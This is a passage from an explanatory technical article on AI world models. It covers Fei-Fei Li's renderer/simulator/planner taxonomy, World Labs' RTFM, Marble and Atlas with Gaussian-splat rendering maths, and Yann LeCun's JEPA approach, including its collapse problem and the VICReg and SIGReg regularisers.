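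The obvious objection is that *π(a | o, g)* is a policy, not a model of anything. A robot could learn which movements suit which images without being able to predict what the cup will do. The survey *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) reserves the term "world model" for models that predict how a system evolves under actions, which would exclude a plain VLA. Li seems to have moved in this direction in her July brief, where she expects a planner to predict the result of an action as well as choose it.

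A mathematical result from Google DeepMind partly rescues the wider usage. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that an agent that is competent at enough different goals must have a model of its environment encoded in its policy. They consider goals made of up to *n* steps, and an agent whose chance of success is always at least *1 − δ* times the best possible. Anyone who can watch such an agent choose can then recover an estimate *p̂* of each transition probability *p*, with an error of at most

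*|p̂ − p| ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )*

In the proof, the agent chooses between two incompatible goals. Suppose a cup slips in one grip out of five, and a robot can aim for either at most ten slips in fifty attempts or more than ten. The robot's first move shows which goal it considers itself more likely to achieve. An observer can work out the probability of a slip by changing the number ten and seeing where the robot switches goals.

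The strength of this guarantee for a particular robot depends on *n*. With *p* = 0.2 and *δ* = 0.1, the guaranteed error is at most 0.08 for goals of 51 steps. For goals of two steps it is 0.60, which is almost no guarantee. Richens and colleagues also proved that a policy that is perfect only at achieving immediate results may reveal nothing about the transition. The robots Li describes mostly perform short tasks with few objects, so the theorem gives little reason to think that they contain a good world model. It also assumes that the agent sees the full state, which a robot with a camera does not. The complaint is therefore fair about many present planners, but it would be much weaker against a robot that could run a kitchen.

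### Why Li calls simulation the linchpin

Li thinks the simulator gets the least public attention of the three and matters most. She argues that renderers aim at visual plausibility, so nobody can trust them to design a building or train a robot, and that planners have yet to prove themselves outside constrained settings. She calls geometry, physics and dynamics "the world itself" and says that both appearance and the consequences of actions can be derived from them. In her view, a model that masters simulation can therefore supply what renderers and planners need, while a model that masters only rendering or planning cannot do the same in return. She told the Bloomberg Tech audience that the simulator was "the linchpin of the three" and that World Labs was working on it, according to a post by the investment firm a16z that traeai reprinted. She therefore has a commercial as well as a scientific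 interest in the conclusion.

The shortcomings of planners do not help Li's case much, because learned simulators are unproven too. The July brief describes these simulators as at an early stage and limited by scarce physical data. Her argument rests mostly on the claim about which kinds of model can be derived from the others.

The claim is sound for appearance. Ordinary graphics software can calculate a picture of a cup from its shape, its glaze, the lamps and the position of the camera. Working out the scene from the picture has no single answer, because a small cup near the camera and a large one further off can produce the same image.

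For actions, it needs some additions. If *G* is the set of states in which the cup is safely in the robot's hand, the best single action is the one that maximises

*Σₛ b(s) Σₛ′∈G p(s′ | s, a)*

The simulator supplies the transition, *p(s′ | s, a)*. The robot also needs perception to estimate its current state, and a search through possible actions, which grows quickly with the number of steps in the task. Li said at Bloomberg Tech that a simulator "could become a planner", and adding perception and search could make it one.

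### Planning with less than the full state

An explicit simulator may not be the best way to build a planner. The full state is enough for planning, but an agent may be able to plan just as well with much less information. For example, a person can carry a cup to the sink without knowing its weight in grams.

Researchers in reinforcement learning have worked out precisely when an agent can ignore a difference between two states. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) reviews several versions of the idea. In *bisimulation*, two states *s₁* and *s₂* belong to the same group if every action earns the same reward in both and leads to each group *C* with the same probability:

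*Σₛ′∈C p(s′ | s₁, a) = Σₛ′∈C p(s′ | s₂, a)*

If a robot's only job is to clear the table, it can plan perfectly without storing a cup's colour, because a blue cup and a white one of the same shape and weight are equivalent for that task. A *predictive state representation* describes the situation entirely by what the agent would observe if it took certain actions, without using any hidden physical quantities. One such prediction is whether the cup would slide far after a nudge, which may be all the robot needs to know about the tea inside.

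An agent's task determines which details it can leave out. A cup's colour matters when somebody asks for the blue one, and a predictive representation made for grasping will not help an architect who wants to move a wall. Li serves architects, film-makers and robot trainers, and cannot know beforehand what each will ask, so she has good reason to want a state that people can inspect and edit. A company that only needs a robot to unload a dishwasher has less reason to want one. *Physical AI* (2026) sensibly concludes that no single representation is best for every physical question.

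Li has left more room for alternatives to explicit simulation than the word "linchpin" suggests. In the November essay she treated the choice between implicit and explicit representations of worlds as an open research question. She asked only that a model be able to output an "explicit, observable state" for the many uses that need one. The July brief says explicit simulation may be an important path to physical validity but "is not the only one", and mentions models that learn to draw, predict and act together, with no simulator in between.

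Li's classification has no separate category for LeCun's world models, which predict how a representation will change. These models don't output pixels or actions. They do output a kind of state, but it consists of numbers that no designer or physics engine could use, so they don't meet Li's requirements for a simulator. LeCun himself rejects the idea that a world model should be a simulator. Adding a search over actions makes the whole system a planner, but not the part that LeCun calls the world model.

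The Shanghai team deals with this by classifying systems on two axes: Li's functions, and whether a system predicts observations, compact representations or explicit three-dimensional structure. On this grid, LeCun's JEPA models are simulators that work with compact representations. Dreamer, an agent that learns by practising in imagined sequences, also uses compact representations but extends into planning, while Genie 3 predicts observations. The grid is an improvement, but JEPA fits only because the team drops Li's requirement that a simulator's output be usable by people and other programs.

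### One model for all three

Li does not expect her categories to last, because all three kinds of model depend on much the same knowledge. She wants a single world model that can draw realistic views, produce accurate structure and plan actions, switching between them as the user needs. She cites robotics laboratories that have taught a trained video generator to predict future images and robot actions together. She also expects hand-written physics engines to merge with models that generate worlds, as zhangxinyue (2025) reported from an interview.

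On 1 September, World Labs introduced Atlas, a model that partly combines the three functions. It generates views, reconstructs scenes in three dimensions and helps to build simulations for robots (World Labs, *Atlas*, 2026). It handles text, images, camera positions and depth maps, so it does not yet output robot actions. According to the Shanghai team, Nvidia's Cosmos 3 already has separate modes for all three functions within one model.

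The Shanghai researchers' main criticism of Li is that sorting systems by their outputs does not explain how to build the internal representation they all share. In their view, pixels, states and actions are just different things to read out of that representation. Li would probably agree that this is unsolved. She calls combining the three kinds of model in one architecture the field's defining open problem, because internet video is plentiful while three-dimensional scenes and robot demonstrations are scarce, and because training a model for visual beauty can make it less precise than a robot needs.

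If the knowledge is shared, training a model on one of these tasks should often make it better at the others. Huang and colleagues offer early, mixed evidence. They found that video generators had learned a good deal of geometry just from learning to produce video, which fits Li's view. But Aether, a version of the generator CogVideoX with extra training on three-dimensional tasks, had a point error about 10% lower than CogVideoX's on the cluttered scenes and about 3% higher on the single objects.

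## How World Labs generates three-dimensional environments

A user exploring a computer-generated village needs a new picture every time they move. A *frame generator* draws each picture from earlier ones and from what the user has just done, without keeping a three-dimensional model of the village. A *scene generator* builds the village once and saves it as a three-dimensional file, which ordinary graphics software draws from wherever the user stands. World Labs has made a frame generator, RTFM, and a scene generator, Marble. Its newest model, Atlas, can do both.

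### Frames and stored scenes

Google's Genie models are the best-known frame generators. Li counts Genie 3 as a renderer. Its predecessor, Genie 2, predicted each frame from the previous frames and the user's keystrokes, so one network served as both graphics engine and physics engine, as *Game Worlds on Tap* pointed out. Project Genie, which Google calls an early research prototype, lets people describe a forest or an alien landscape and then walk, fly or drive through it while the model creates the ground ahead of them. Overworld's adaptive games, such as the spooky forest in the June coverage, also work frame by frame, as does Odyssey-2 Pro, which streams video at 22 frames a second. A user can type "a kitten appears" during a session and the scene changes at once, according to eWeek's *World Models Just Got Their GPT-2 Moment*, but at launch sessions lasted only minutes.

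Memory is the hard part of generating an environment frame by frame. When a user looks at a cottage with a green door, walks around it and comes back, a frame generator can redraw the door correctly only if it still uses the frames that showed it. Otherwise, it will draw a plausible door, which may be red or on the other side of the window.

Keeping every frame would solve this, but the amount of computation would grow quickly. According to World Labs' *RTFM* (2025), 4K video at 60 frames a second would require more than 100,000 tokens a second, so an hour would require more than 360 million. Each frame would also take more computation than the one before it, because the model would have more earlier frames to process. Even at 20 frames a second, a model that compares each new frame with all the earlier ones would make about 72 million comparisons in ten minutes.

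RTFM (Real-Time Frame Model), which World Labs released as a research preview in October 2025, avoids most of that work. It stores every frame with a *pose*, the position and direction of the imaginary camera. To draw a new view, it retrieves only the stored frames with nearby poses, a technique World Labs calls "context juggling". If it retrieved a hypothetical 16 frames each time, the ten minutes would take 192,000 comparisons. When the user returns to the front of the cottage, the retrieved frames include the green door, however long ago the user saw it. RTFM runs on a single H100, an Nvidia data-centre chip, and World Labs says its worlds last as long as users want to explore them.

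Using the nearest stored frames works as long as nothing in the village changes. If the user could open the door, those frames would still show it shut, and the model would need a way to identify which frames were out of date. World Labs lists support for worlds that move and respond as a future extension of RTFM.

Marble, World Labs' scene generator, stores each scene in a file, so details such as the colour of a door don't change. Its scenes can have other flaws. The back of a table or the far corner of a room may be less crisp than the middle of the scene, and some areas break down into visual debris. Because these flaws stay in place, users can find and repair them.

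| | Frame generator | Scene generator |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | Genie 3, RTFM, Overworld's games | Marble |
| Returning to a place | Looks the same only if the model consults the right earlier frames | Looks the same every time |
| Cost | A powerful chip for as long as the user explores | Some minutes of computation once, then ordinary graphics hardware |
| Editing | The user types a new prompt or event, and the change may not last | The user alters objects, materials or layout and saves the result |
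| Typical failure | Things change while out of sight | Blurred or broken areas, and nothing moves |

skills.sh's *world labs api*, a third-party guide to an early version of Marble, gives an idea of the one-off cost. A world made from a text prompt took about five minutes and used 1,580 credits, or $1.26. A rough draft took 30 to 45 seconds and cost 18 cents.

### How Gaussian splats make a picture

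Marble stores a full-quality scene as about two million *Gaussian splats*, which are soft, coloured, partly transparent blobs. Researchers at Inria in France and the Max Planck Institute for Informatics in Germany introduced this way of representing scenes in 2023, and it soon caught on because its images look like photographs and computers can draw them quickly.

Each blob is a short list of numbers. Three give the position of its centre. Three lengths and a rotation give its shape and orientation, so it can be a ball, a rod or a thin disc. The rest give its colour and opacity. In many versions the colour also varies with the direction of view, so the shine on a glazed cup moves as the viewer does. The blobs are called "Gaussian" because their opacity follows a bell curve, highest at the centre and falling outwards without ever reaching zero.

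To draw the scene, the software first projects every blob onto the screen. A round blob of radius *R* at distance *z* from the camera becomes a disc of radius

*r = fR / z*

where *f* is the camera's focal length measured in pixels. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a blob with a radius of 1 centimetre seen from 2 metres away has a radius of 5 pixels on the screen. A stretched blob becomes an ellipse.

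Next the software works out how much each blob covers a given pixel. If *q* is the blob's opacity at its centre and *d* is the distance in pixels between that centre and the pixel, the coverage is

*α = q exp(−d² / 2r²)*

For a blob with *q* = 0.5 and a radius of 5 pixels, a pixel 5 pixels from the centre gets *α* = 0.5 × 0.61, or about 0.3. For an elliptical blob, a small matrix replaces *r²*, so the blob fades faster in one direction than in the other.

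The last step is to sort the blobs from nearest to farthest and blend them:

*C = Σᵢ cᵢ αᵢ Πⱼ<ᵢ (1 − αⱼ)*

*C* is the final colour of the pixel and *cᵢ* is the colour of blob *i*. Colours are amounts of red, green and blue, each between 0 and 1. The product at the end is the share of the view that the nearer blobs leave uncovered. For example, a pixel might show a blue cup seen through a wisp of steam, with a wooden shelf behind the cup.

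| Blob, nearest first | Colour | *α* | Share left uncovered | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.270, 0.270, 0.270 |
| Blue glaze | 0.1, 0.2, 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.56 | 0.056, 0.112, 0.392 |
| Wooden shelf | 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.14 | 0.126 | 0.076, 0.050, 0.025 |

The contributions add up to about 0.40 red, 0.43 green and 0.69 blue, a misty blue. From the other side, the wood would be in front and have a weight of 0.9, so the pixel would be brown.

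The usual way to find two million suitable blobs is to start from photographs of a real place. Software draws the blobs as seen from where each photograph was taken, compares the result with the photograph, and adjusts every blob slightly to reduce the difference, repeating this thousands of times. This works because all the formulas above are smooth, so calculus gives the direction in which to change each number. The method normally needs many photographs and recovers only what they show. Marble can start from one picture or a sentence, so it has to make up whatever that input leaves out.

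### Why a splat has no surface

The fitting procedure scores splats only on whether they produce the right pictures. A white wall can look much the same whether its splats form a neat sheet or a fog several centimetres deep. This rarely bothers a viewer, but a physics engine needs the exact position of the surface where a cup meets a table, and a splat has no edge. The opacity of a splat with a radius of 1 centimetre falls to half its central value 1.2 centimetres out and to a tenth 2.1 centimetres out, and there is no more reason to treat one distance as the surface than the other. A ball dropped into a scene made only of splats falls straight through the floor, because a standard engine detects nothing there for it to collide with.

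A *collision mesh*, or collider, supplies the surface that splats lack. It is an invisible shell of triangles whose corners have exact positions, so an engine can calculate when a moving object would cross one of them. The player sees the splats but bumps into the triangles. World Labs' *Mesh export* gives a first-person shooting game as an example of the simple physics this allows.

Marble's colliders are coarse, with 100,000 to 200,000 triangles each. A bare hall 10 metres square and 3 metres high has 320 square metres of floor, walls and ceiling. If 150,000 triangles covered it evenly, each would be about 6.5 centimetres along its short sides, which is small enough for a wall but too big to model the handle of a cup. World Labs also offers detailed meshes, with either about 600,000 triangles and surface textures or a million triangles and colours stored at their corners, but these can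 take up to an hour to generate.

Automatic colliders don't suit every project. World Labs' *Collider Builder* describes a tool for people who would rather draw boxes, spheres and cylinders over a splat scene by hand. Li lists scale among the problems of generated geometry. According to *World Labs Releases Marble Update*, a later version of Marble made its exports "roughly scaled and grounded by default". Approximate scale may be good enough for a game, but in a physics simulation, an object that is 10% too large in every dimension will be 33% too heavy at the same density.

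A collider also contains only shape. Before anyone can push the cup along the table, a developer has to separate it from the table and give it a weight and a coefficient of friction. A drawer is only a raised area on the front of a cabinet until the developer cuts it out and makes it able to slide.

### Marble

World Labs previewed Marble in September 2025 and released it to the public on 12 November. Marble accepts text, a single image, several images of different parts of a place, a short video or a rough three-dimensional layout, and it produces splats, meshes or video. *Generated, Editable Virtual Spaces* emphasized that Marble's spaces persist, whereas most models of the time generated a space as the user moved through it and kept nothing the user could return to.

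World Labs' *Marble* (2025) focuses mostly on control. A user can ask for black granite counters throughout a kitchen, or replace the back wall of a restaurant with a stage. If a corner looks poor, the user can select it and have Marble generate more detail there. Users can also join several worlds, which is how World Labs built a long train.

Users who need an exact layout can work in Chisel, an editor where they set out walls and furniture as plain boxes and planes, then describe the style in words. The same boxes can become a museum with wooden floors or a Scandinavian bedroom with a view of glaciers. A film designer who needs the door two metres from the bed can put it there, which is very hard to do with a text prompt.

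World Labs opened Marble to other companies' software in January 2026 through the World API. According to its *release notes* (2026), in April it added two models, Marble 1.1 and Marble 1.1 Plus, and kept the original as Marble 1.0.

### Atlas

Atlas was available only to selected partners when it launched in September. World Labs trained it from scratch on text, images, video and three-dimensional data, and plans to use it in future versions of Marble. The company calls Atlas a "multimodal autoregressive diffusion transformer".

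A transformer is the type of network behind LLMs, and "autoregressive" means that Atlas, like them, produces a sequence one item at a time, each depending on those before it. "Multimodal" means that an item can be text, an image, a camera pose or a depth map, which records how far away each pixel is. Every image and depth map comes with its pose, so the model always knows where in space a picture belongs. "Diffusion" is the method of producing each item. In training, the developers mix a real picture *x* with random noise *ε*:

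*x_λ = (1 − λ)x + λε*

The network takes the mixture as input and learns to predict *ε − x*, the direction from picture to noise. To create a new picture, it starts from pure noise, at *λ* = 1, and takes small steps in the opposite direction until *λ* reaches 0. More steps take longer and usually give a better picture.

Because every picture has a place, a user can position two unrelated photographs some distance apart and have Atlas invent the hallway between them. It can produce up to a minute of video at 1440p, a resolution above high definition, along any camera path. For a stored scene, it generates extra views together with their depth. If the camera is at *k*, and *u* is the direction through a pixel of depth *z*, the matching point in space is

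*X = k + zu*

Applied to every pixel of every view, this gives a cloud of points, which Atlas then fills in and turns into splats.

World Labs uses three photographs of a property to show how much of a scene its model, Atlas, makes up. Given only the first, Atlas generates an aerial view with an accurate garden and an imaginary neighbourhood. With the second photograph it corrects the cottage beside the garden, and with the third it corrects the main house. "The more it sees, the less it imagines", the company writes. An architect surveying a real building would still need to know which walls were photographed and which were invented, and the finished picture does not show this.

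World Labs reports two tests that it organised itself. In the first, outside raters watched pairs of videos and judged which followed a requested camera movement better. They preferred Atlas to MiniMax H3 in 75% of votes, to Google's Gemini Omni Flash in 81% and to Seedance 2.5 in 94%. The comparison was uneven because Atlas received the camera path as exact coordinates, while the others received a description in words. The company acknowledges that better prompts might have helped some of them. The result is good evidence that coordinates direct a camera better than words do, but it does not show which model represents space best.

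In the second, more useful test, Atlas and five recent open-source models, all specialised in reconstruction, received photographs with their camera poses and had to place every pixel in three dimensions. The error is the distance between the predicted and true points, as a percentage of the true point's distance from the camera.

| Test set | Atlas | Best of the five others |
|---|---|---|
| DTU (small objects) | 0.86% | 0.97% |
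| ETH3D (buildings and grounds) | 0.93% | 1.14% |
| KITTI (street scenes from a car) | 6.00% | 6.02% |
| NRGBD (computer-made rooms) | 0.65% | 1.05% |
| 7-Scenes (rooms) | 3.78% | 3.93% |
| Tanks and Temples (large objects and buildings) | 4.24% | 4.02% |
| ScanNet (rooms) | 1.24% | 1.57% |
| Average | 2.53% | 2.87% |

Atlas's error was on average 12% lower than that of the strongest specialist, though it was higher on Tanks and Temples and nearly equal on KITTI. That is impressive for a model that also makes videos, but an error of 2.5% is still 10 centimetres at 4 metres. The test covers only points that appear in the photographs, so it doesn't measure the quality of what Atlas generates beyond them.

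World Labs announced all this in a blog post, which it asks researchers to cite. The company described the training data only as large and diverse, and did not disclose the number of parameters or the amount of computation used in training. It says larger versions gained new abilities but gives no measurements. By mid-November, it had listed two more research posts on Atlas but no technical paper. One, dated 5 November, introduced Frameboy, a version of Atlas for exploring worlds in real time.

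The other marked the general release on 12 November, with web tools, a developer interface and a connection to the modelling program Blender. In September, SiliconANGLE had written in *Fei-Fei Li’s World Labs debuts Atlas* (2026) that the real test would come when ordinary users could try to repeat the company's results. The Chinese technology site ifanr was one of the first to try, in *李飞飞最新世界模型正式开放，我用它一句话造出重庆山城* (2026). It gave the new version of Chisel a childish drawing of houses, a tree, a winding path and a smiling sun. The software made a reference picture, then an AI agent built a plain white model of the scene, added windows and signs, chose camera positions and repaired parts that floated or passed through each other. Atlas turned the model into finished images.

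The agent that builds the environments runs on Gemini 4 Argon, one of Google's general-purpose models. So in World Labs' own tool, a model descended from chatbots places the walls, and Atlas generates their appearance. This division of work is sensible, and it suggests that knowledge of layout is easier to get from a language model than Li's essays might lead readers to expect.

New users get 10,000 free credits, enough for two complete splat scenes at 5,000 credits each. A single new view costs 50 credits. *World Labs Atlas for 3D world creation* (Foroudian, 2026) reports unconfirmed prices of $5 for a splat scene and $0.50 a minute for real-time exploration. If they are correct, buying a scene is cheaper than exploring it in real time for more than ten minutes.

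### Games, films, buildings and headsets

Game developers mainly use the stored scenes as settings. They can import a Marble world into Unreal or Unity, the two most widely used game engines, and add characters, rules and physics there. Rosebud, which sells a tool for making games with AI, offers to do this for people who cannot program. Frame generators, which draw the scene as the player moves, could let a forest react in ways no programmer planned. But games also have to keep track of what the player did earlier, such as opening a gate an hour ago, and frame generators do this poorly.

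Preview, a workspace for directors that uses the World API, turns a still image into a space in which they can look for camera angles and save 4K stills, according to World Labs' *Announcing the World API* (2026). Escape.ai uses the API to turn scenes from finished films into places that viewers can walk around. Atlas adds the "bullet time" effect, in which the action freezes while the camera circles it. This used to require a studio full of cameras, but World Labs' engineers filmed their examples with three to five phones and action cameras on tripods and clamps.

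In architecture, the technology appeals mainly because it speeds up the sketching stage. Fenestra lets designers turn a drawing into a space that they and their clients can walk through together, and Interior AI does something similar for people redecorating a home. SHoP Architects, a firm that has tried the technology, says it will make it much easier for designers and clients to understand each other. This praise comes from World Labs' own announcement, which gives no figures for time or money saved. Foroudian recommends Atlas for early ideas rather than final work until its costs and the quality of its meshes are clearer. That seems fair for buildings, where an error of a few centimetres can matter.

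Marble worlds also open directly in Apple's Vision Pro and Meta's Quest 3 headsets, according to *World Labs Formally Launches Marble, A Generative World Model*. Stored scenes work well in virtual reality. A headset has to show each eye a slightly different picture, and depth must be consistent between the two or the viewer feels ill. With splats, the software draws the same blobs from two positions about 6 centimetres apart. A frame generator would have to produce two matching videos at once.

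### Which products model forces and motion

Of Li's three functions, RTFM performs only rendering. Marble does part of a simulator's job, and Atlas does both. None of these systems plans actions.

World Labs' models have little to do with forces. A full simulator has to predict what an action will change, but someone exploring a scene in RTFM or Atlas can only move the camera, which does not change the objects in the scene. Marble's scenes are still. It can add drifting smoke, flames and flowing water to an exported video, but not to the stored scene. Atlas learns about time from the footage people give it and can show a filmed event from a new angle, but a user cannot specify a two-newton push on a cup and get back the distance it slides.

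Genie and Odyssey-2 Pro have the opposite strengths and weaknesses. They model motion, since a key press or typed command changes what happens next, but they output it as pixels. A user can watch the cup slide but has no way to ask where it stopped or whether a heavier cup would have slid as far.

When World Labs launched Marble, it named interaction as the main opportunity for later models. It now says Atlas "aids in" building simulations, mainly for training robots, in which rigid, jointed and soft objects affect one another. The objects' weights and friction still have to come from another source.

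## LeCun's method of predicting abstract representations

LeCun wants a world model to predict an abstract representation of a scene rather than what a camera will see next. On the Unsupervised Learning podcast in May, he explained why with the example of someone pushing an upright water bottle near the top. The bottle may tip over, but nobody can say which way it will fall, and an abstract representation can leave out the direction.

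### Which way the bottle falls

Suppose the bottle always lands in one of two places, −1 on the left or +1 on the right, with equal probability. If a model must give a single forecast *c*, its expected squared error is

*½(c − 1)² + ½(c + 1)² = c² + 1*

The best forecast is *c* = 0, where the bottle never lands, and the expected squared error is 1. A bigger network would do no better, because nothing in the picture reveals the direction.

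Now suppose the representation is a single number, 1 for "fallen" and 0 for "standing". The bottle gets a 1 whichever way it falls, so the model can predict the number with an error of 0. If one push in ten failed to topple the bottle, the best forecast would be 0.9 and the expected squared error would be 0.09, still far below 1.

About ten years ago, LeCun and two colleagues trained a network to predict two video frames from the previous four. He told an audience in Zurich that its pictures came out blurry because it averaged several possible futures. He also asked them to imagine a camera turning slowly across the lecture hall. A model could guess that there would be more seats, but not which ones were empty or what the people in the other seats looked like. Meta's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason*, an early account of his ideas, gives the example of a driver,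 who may need to anticipate other cars but not the position of each leaf on the roadside trees.

LeCun thinks science works by leaving out such details. In their published conversation, LeCun and Manyika discuss the ideal gas law, which predicts the pressure of a gas from its temperature and volume without using the position or speed of any molecule. Physicists chose those variables, but LeCun wants a network to find suitable ones for a kitchen or a chemical plant.

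LeCun says text avoids the problem because a vocabulary is finite. An LLM can give "left" and "right" a probability of one half each, whereas nobody can list every possible video frame. Even a 16-by-16-pixel picture, with each pixel black or white, has 2²⁵⁶ possible versions, or about 10⁷⁷. But the contrast is weaker than it sounds, because a hundred-word passage also has too many versions to list. LLMs get around this by predicting one token at a time, and image models have ways around it too.

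### Why diffusion models do not blur

The usual reply to LeCun is that modern video generators don't average the possible futures. They pick one. A diffusion model, the type of generator behind Atlas, also learns by minimising a squared error, but it makes a new forecast at every step as it removes the noise. Call the true outcome *x*, which is −1 or +1, and its mixture with noise *m*, where *λ* is the share of noise, as in Atlas's training. The best forecast of *x* from the mixture is

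*E[x | m] = tanh((1 − λ)m / λ²)*

where *E* stands for the average and tanh is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to +1. With pure noise, at *λ* = 1, the forecast is 0, the same useless average as before. At *λ* = 0.5, a mixture of *m* = 0.5 gives 0.76, and at *λ* = 0.2 the same *m* gives almost exactly 1. An early, accidental lean to the right therefore grows into a definite fall to the right. Different noise would produce a fall to the left, and over many runs each would happen about half the time.

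LeCun accepts that diffusion models make attractive videos. In Zurich he asked whether they understand the world and answered, "The evidence is no." He added that a generator has to produce only one plausible video, which is much easier than representing all the plausible ones. He also said that most generators first predict a compressed representation and then turn it into pixels.

The point about compression does little to support LeCun's argument. Engineers design the compressed code so that a decoder can rebuild the picture from it, so the code has to record which side the bottle lands on. His verdict on understanding is also too sweeping. Esmati and colleagues found that activity inside a video generator separated physically possible clips from impossible ones better than activity inside V-JEPA 2 did, although V-JEPA 2 is a model of the type LeCun favors.

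A better argument for LeCun's method is that it takes less computation. To estimate how likely a push is to topple the bottle, a robot that predicts video would have to generate many videos and count those in which the bottle falls. With 100 videos and a true probability of one half, the estimate would typically be off by about 5 percentage points. A model that predicts "fallen" directly can give the probability in a single prediction, without generating details such as the label on the bottle.

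### Two encoders and a predictor

LeCun's alternative is the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, where "embedding" means a representation. He published the idea in a long 2022 paper, after about ten years of mostly failed attempts to train generative world models. In slides for a September 2025 talk, he describes it using an observation *x*, a later or altered observation *y*, and the action *a* that leads from *x* to *y*.

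Training on the bottle would go like this. An encoder, *E*, turns a clip of a hand approaching the upright bottle into a list of numbers, *E(x)*. A second encoder, of the same design, turns the clip of the next second into *E(y)*. A predictor, *P*, takes *E(x)* and the action, here the height and force of the push, and outputs its guess at *E(y)*. The loss, the quantity that training reduces, is

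*L = ‖P(E(x), a) − E(y)‖² + R*

The first part is the squared distance between the guess and the target. *R* is an extra term, which the next part of this section explains. If *E(y)* includes which side the bottle fell on, the predictor will often be wrong and the loss will stay high. Training can lower the loss by changing the encoder to leave out the side, without anyone having to label it as unimportant.

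The action input is optional. I-JEPA, a version for still images, hides part of a picture and predicts the representation of the hidden part. V-JEPA does the same with video. Both give the predictor the position of the hidden part instead of an action, so they are not yet world models in LeCun's sense.

### Why a JEPA can collapse

A model that predicts pixels has a fixed target, because the camera supplies it. A JEPA makes its own target, and that allows a useless solution. Suppose the encoder gives every input the same list of numbers, *c*, and the predictor always outputs *c* too. The prediction error is

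*‖c − c‖² = 0*

An encoder that gives every input the same representation achieves the lowest possible prediction error, but its output can't be used to distinguish a bottle from a bus. This failure is called *collapse*. It can also be partial, as when only ten of the 1,000 numbers in a representation vary independently.

LeCun describes the prediction error as the height of a landscape in which each point is a pair of observations. Pairs that belong together should lie in valleys, and other pairs should lie higher up. In a collapsed model, the whole landscape is flat. Engineers can prevent this by raising the error for chosen pairs that don't belong together, or by limiting how much of the landscape can have low error.

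*Contrastive training* gives the network mismatched pairs, such as a standing bottle and a passing bus, and penalises it for representing them similarly. CLIP, which matches images with captions and provides the image processing for many chatbots, was trained this way. Comparing every input in a batch with every other takes far more computation as the batch grows, since 256 inputs make 32,640 pairs and 1,024 make 523,776.

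I-JEPA and V-JEPA use a *slowly updated second encoder* instead. Training adjusts only the first encoder, with weights *w*. After each step, the weights of the second, *w̄*, move a little towards them:

*w̄ ← m w̄ + (1 − m)w*

With *m* = 0.99, the second encoder takes about 69 steps to close half the gap, so the target cannot jump to the prediction. This works well in practice, but a constant encoder would still have a prediction error of zero, so the loss itself does not rule out collapse. In *LeJEPA*, Balestriero and LeCun (2025) call such training brittle and its loss a poor guide to how useful the resulting model will be.

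*VICReg*, which Adrien Bardes, Jean Ponce and LeCun introduced in 2021, adds two penalties to the loss. The first applies if any number in the representation varies too little across a batch of inputs, so an encoder that gives every input the same representation always incurs it. The second applies if two numbers in the representation rise and fall together, because one then repeats information in the other.

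These penalties still miss some forms of repetition. Suppose the first number, *z₁*, follows a bell curve, and a coin toss determines whether the second, *z₂*, equals *z₁* or −*z₁*. On a graph, the points form an X. Both numbers vary enough and their covariance is zero, so VICReg doesn't penalize them, even though *z₁* determines *z₂* except for its sign.

### Matching a bell curve from every direction

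Balestriero and LeCun's remedy, *SIGReg*, would detect the X. It projects the points onto a line and checks whether the projections follow a bell curve. On a line at 45 degrees to the axes, half the points in the X land exactly on 0, which would not happen with a bell curve. A theorem guarantees that if the projections match the bell curve in every direction, the whole cloud of points follows a standard Gaussian, a round, many-dimensional bell curve whose numbers are independent.

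For a batch of *N* representations *zₙ* and a direction *u*, the penalty is

*T(u) = N ∫ |(1/N) Σₙ exp(itu·zₙ) − exp(−t²/2)|² exp(−t²/2) dt*

The sum describes the projected points as a combination of waves, and the term after it is the value a perfect Gaussian would give. For 256 inputs whose representations follow the Gaussian, *T* averages about 1.1. For a constant encoder it is at least 105, so collapse no longer gives the lowest loss.

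SIGReg averages this penalty over many random directions and draws new ones at every training step. In the complete method, LeJEPA, the recommended weights are 5% for the penalty and 95% for the prediction error. LeJEPA needs no second, slower encoder and, for images, no separate predictor. Balestriero and LeCun chose the Gaussian because they proved that it minimises the worst-case error when the representation's future use is unknown. The projection method appears as VICReg in a machine-made transcript of LeCun's Zurich talk, but in the papers that name refers to the earlier method.

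In November 2026, Das and Chaudhari showed in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be* that SIGReg can miss partial collapse. They confined batches of 256 representations, each with 64 numbers, to 48 independent dimensions. After they adjusted the points to minimise the penalty, every batch passed SIGReg's test for being Gaussian. With only 32 dimensions, 90% still passed.

Testing more directions did not help. The confined points spread slightly more in some directions than in others, and the test has to distinguish this from chance differences. When the points are confined to 48 dimensions out of 64, the real differences have a variance of about 0.010, while chance alone produces about 0.008 in a batch of 256. With 1,024 inputs, the variance from chance falls to 0.002, and SIGReg rejects the batches.

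Das and Chaudhari also dispute the choice of a Gaussian as the target. The proof in its favour concerns the worst possible task, but real tasks have structure that a less even representation could exploit. They found that training tends to place the representations of ambiguous images closer to zero, while a Gaussian requires distance from zero to be independent of direction. Their replacement, PolarReg, drops that requirement. On ImageNet-1k, a standard set of labelled photographs, it matched the accuracy of LeJEPA and its variants with 4.7 times fewer passes through the data, and its final accuracy was 1.8 percentage points higher. SIGReg does prevent complete collapse, but it can probably be improved on.

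### Results on images and video

The early case for JEPA was based on a comparison with *masked autoencoders*, which hide parts of an image and fill in the missing pixels. In Zurich, LeCun said that I-JEPA gave better results than a masked autoencoder and trained much faster, though he gave no figures. He added that all the best self-supervised systems for representing images and video now use joint embedding rather than reconstruction.

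LeJEPA's results are mainly an advance on earlier JEPAs. Researchers usually test such models by freezing the encoder and training a simple classifier on its output. By that test, LeJEPA reached 79% accuracy on ImageNet-1k. Balestriero and LeCun also compared it with I-JEPA on eight other sets of images, including textures, cars, flowers and food:

| Labelled images per category | LeJEPA, 304 million parameters, 100 passes | I-JEPA, 632 million parameters, 300 passes |
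|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.6% | 30.2% |
| 10 | 61.0% | 60.5% |
| All available | 79.5% | 78.5% |

LeJEPA did about as well with half the parameters and a third of the training passes. An improved I-JEPA still scored higher in all three rows, at 32.1%, 62.9% and 80.7%. Image classification also suits a method that discards detail, because a photograph of a cat has the same label whichever way the cat is facing.

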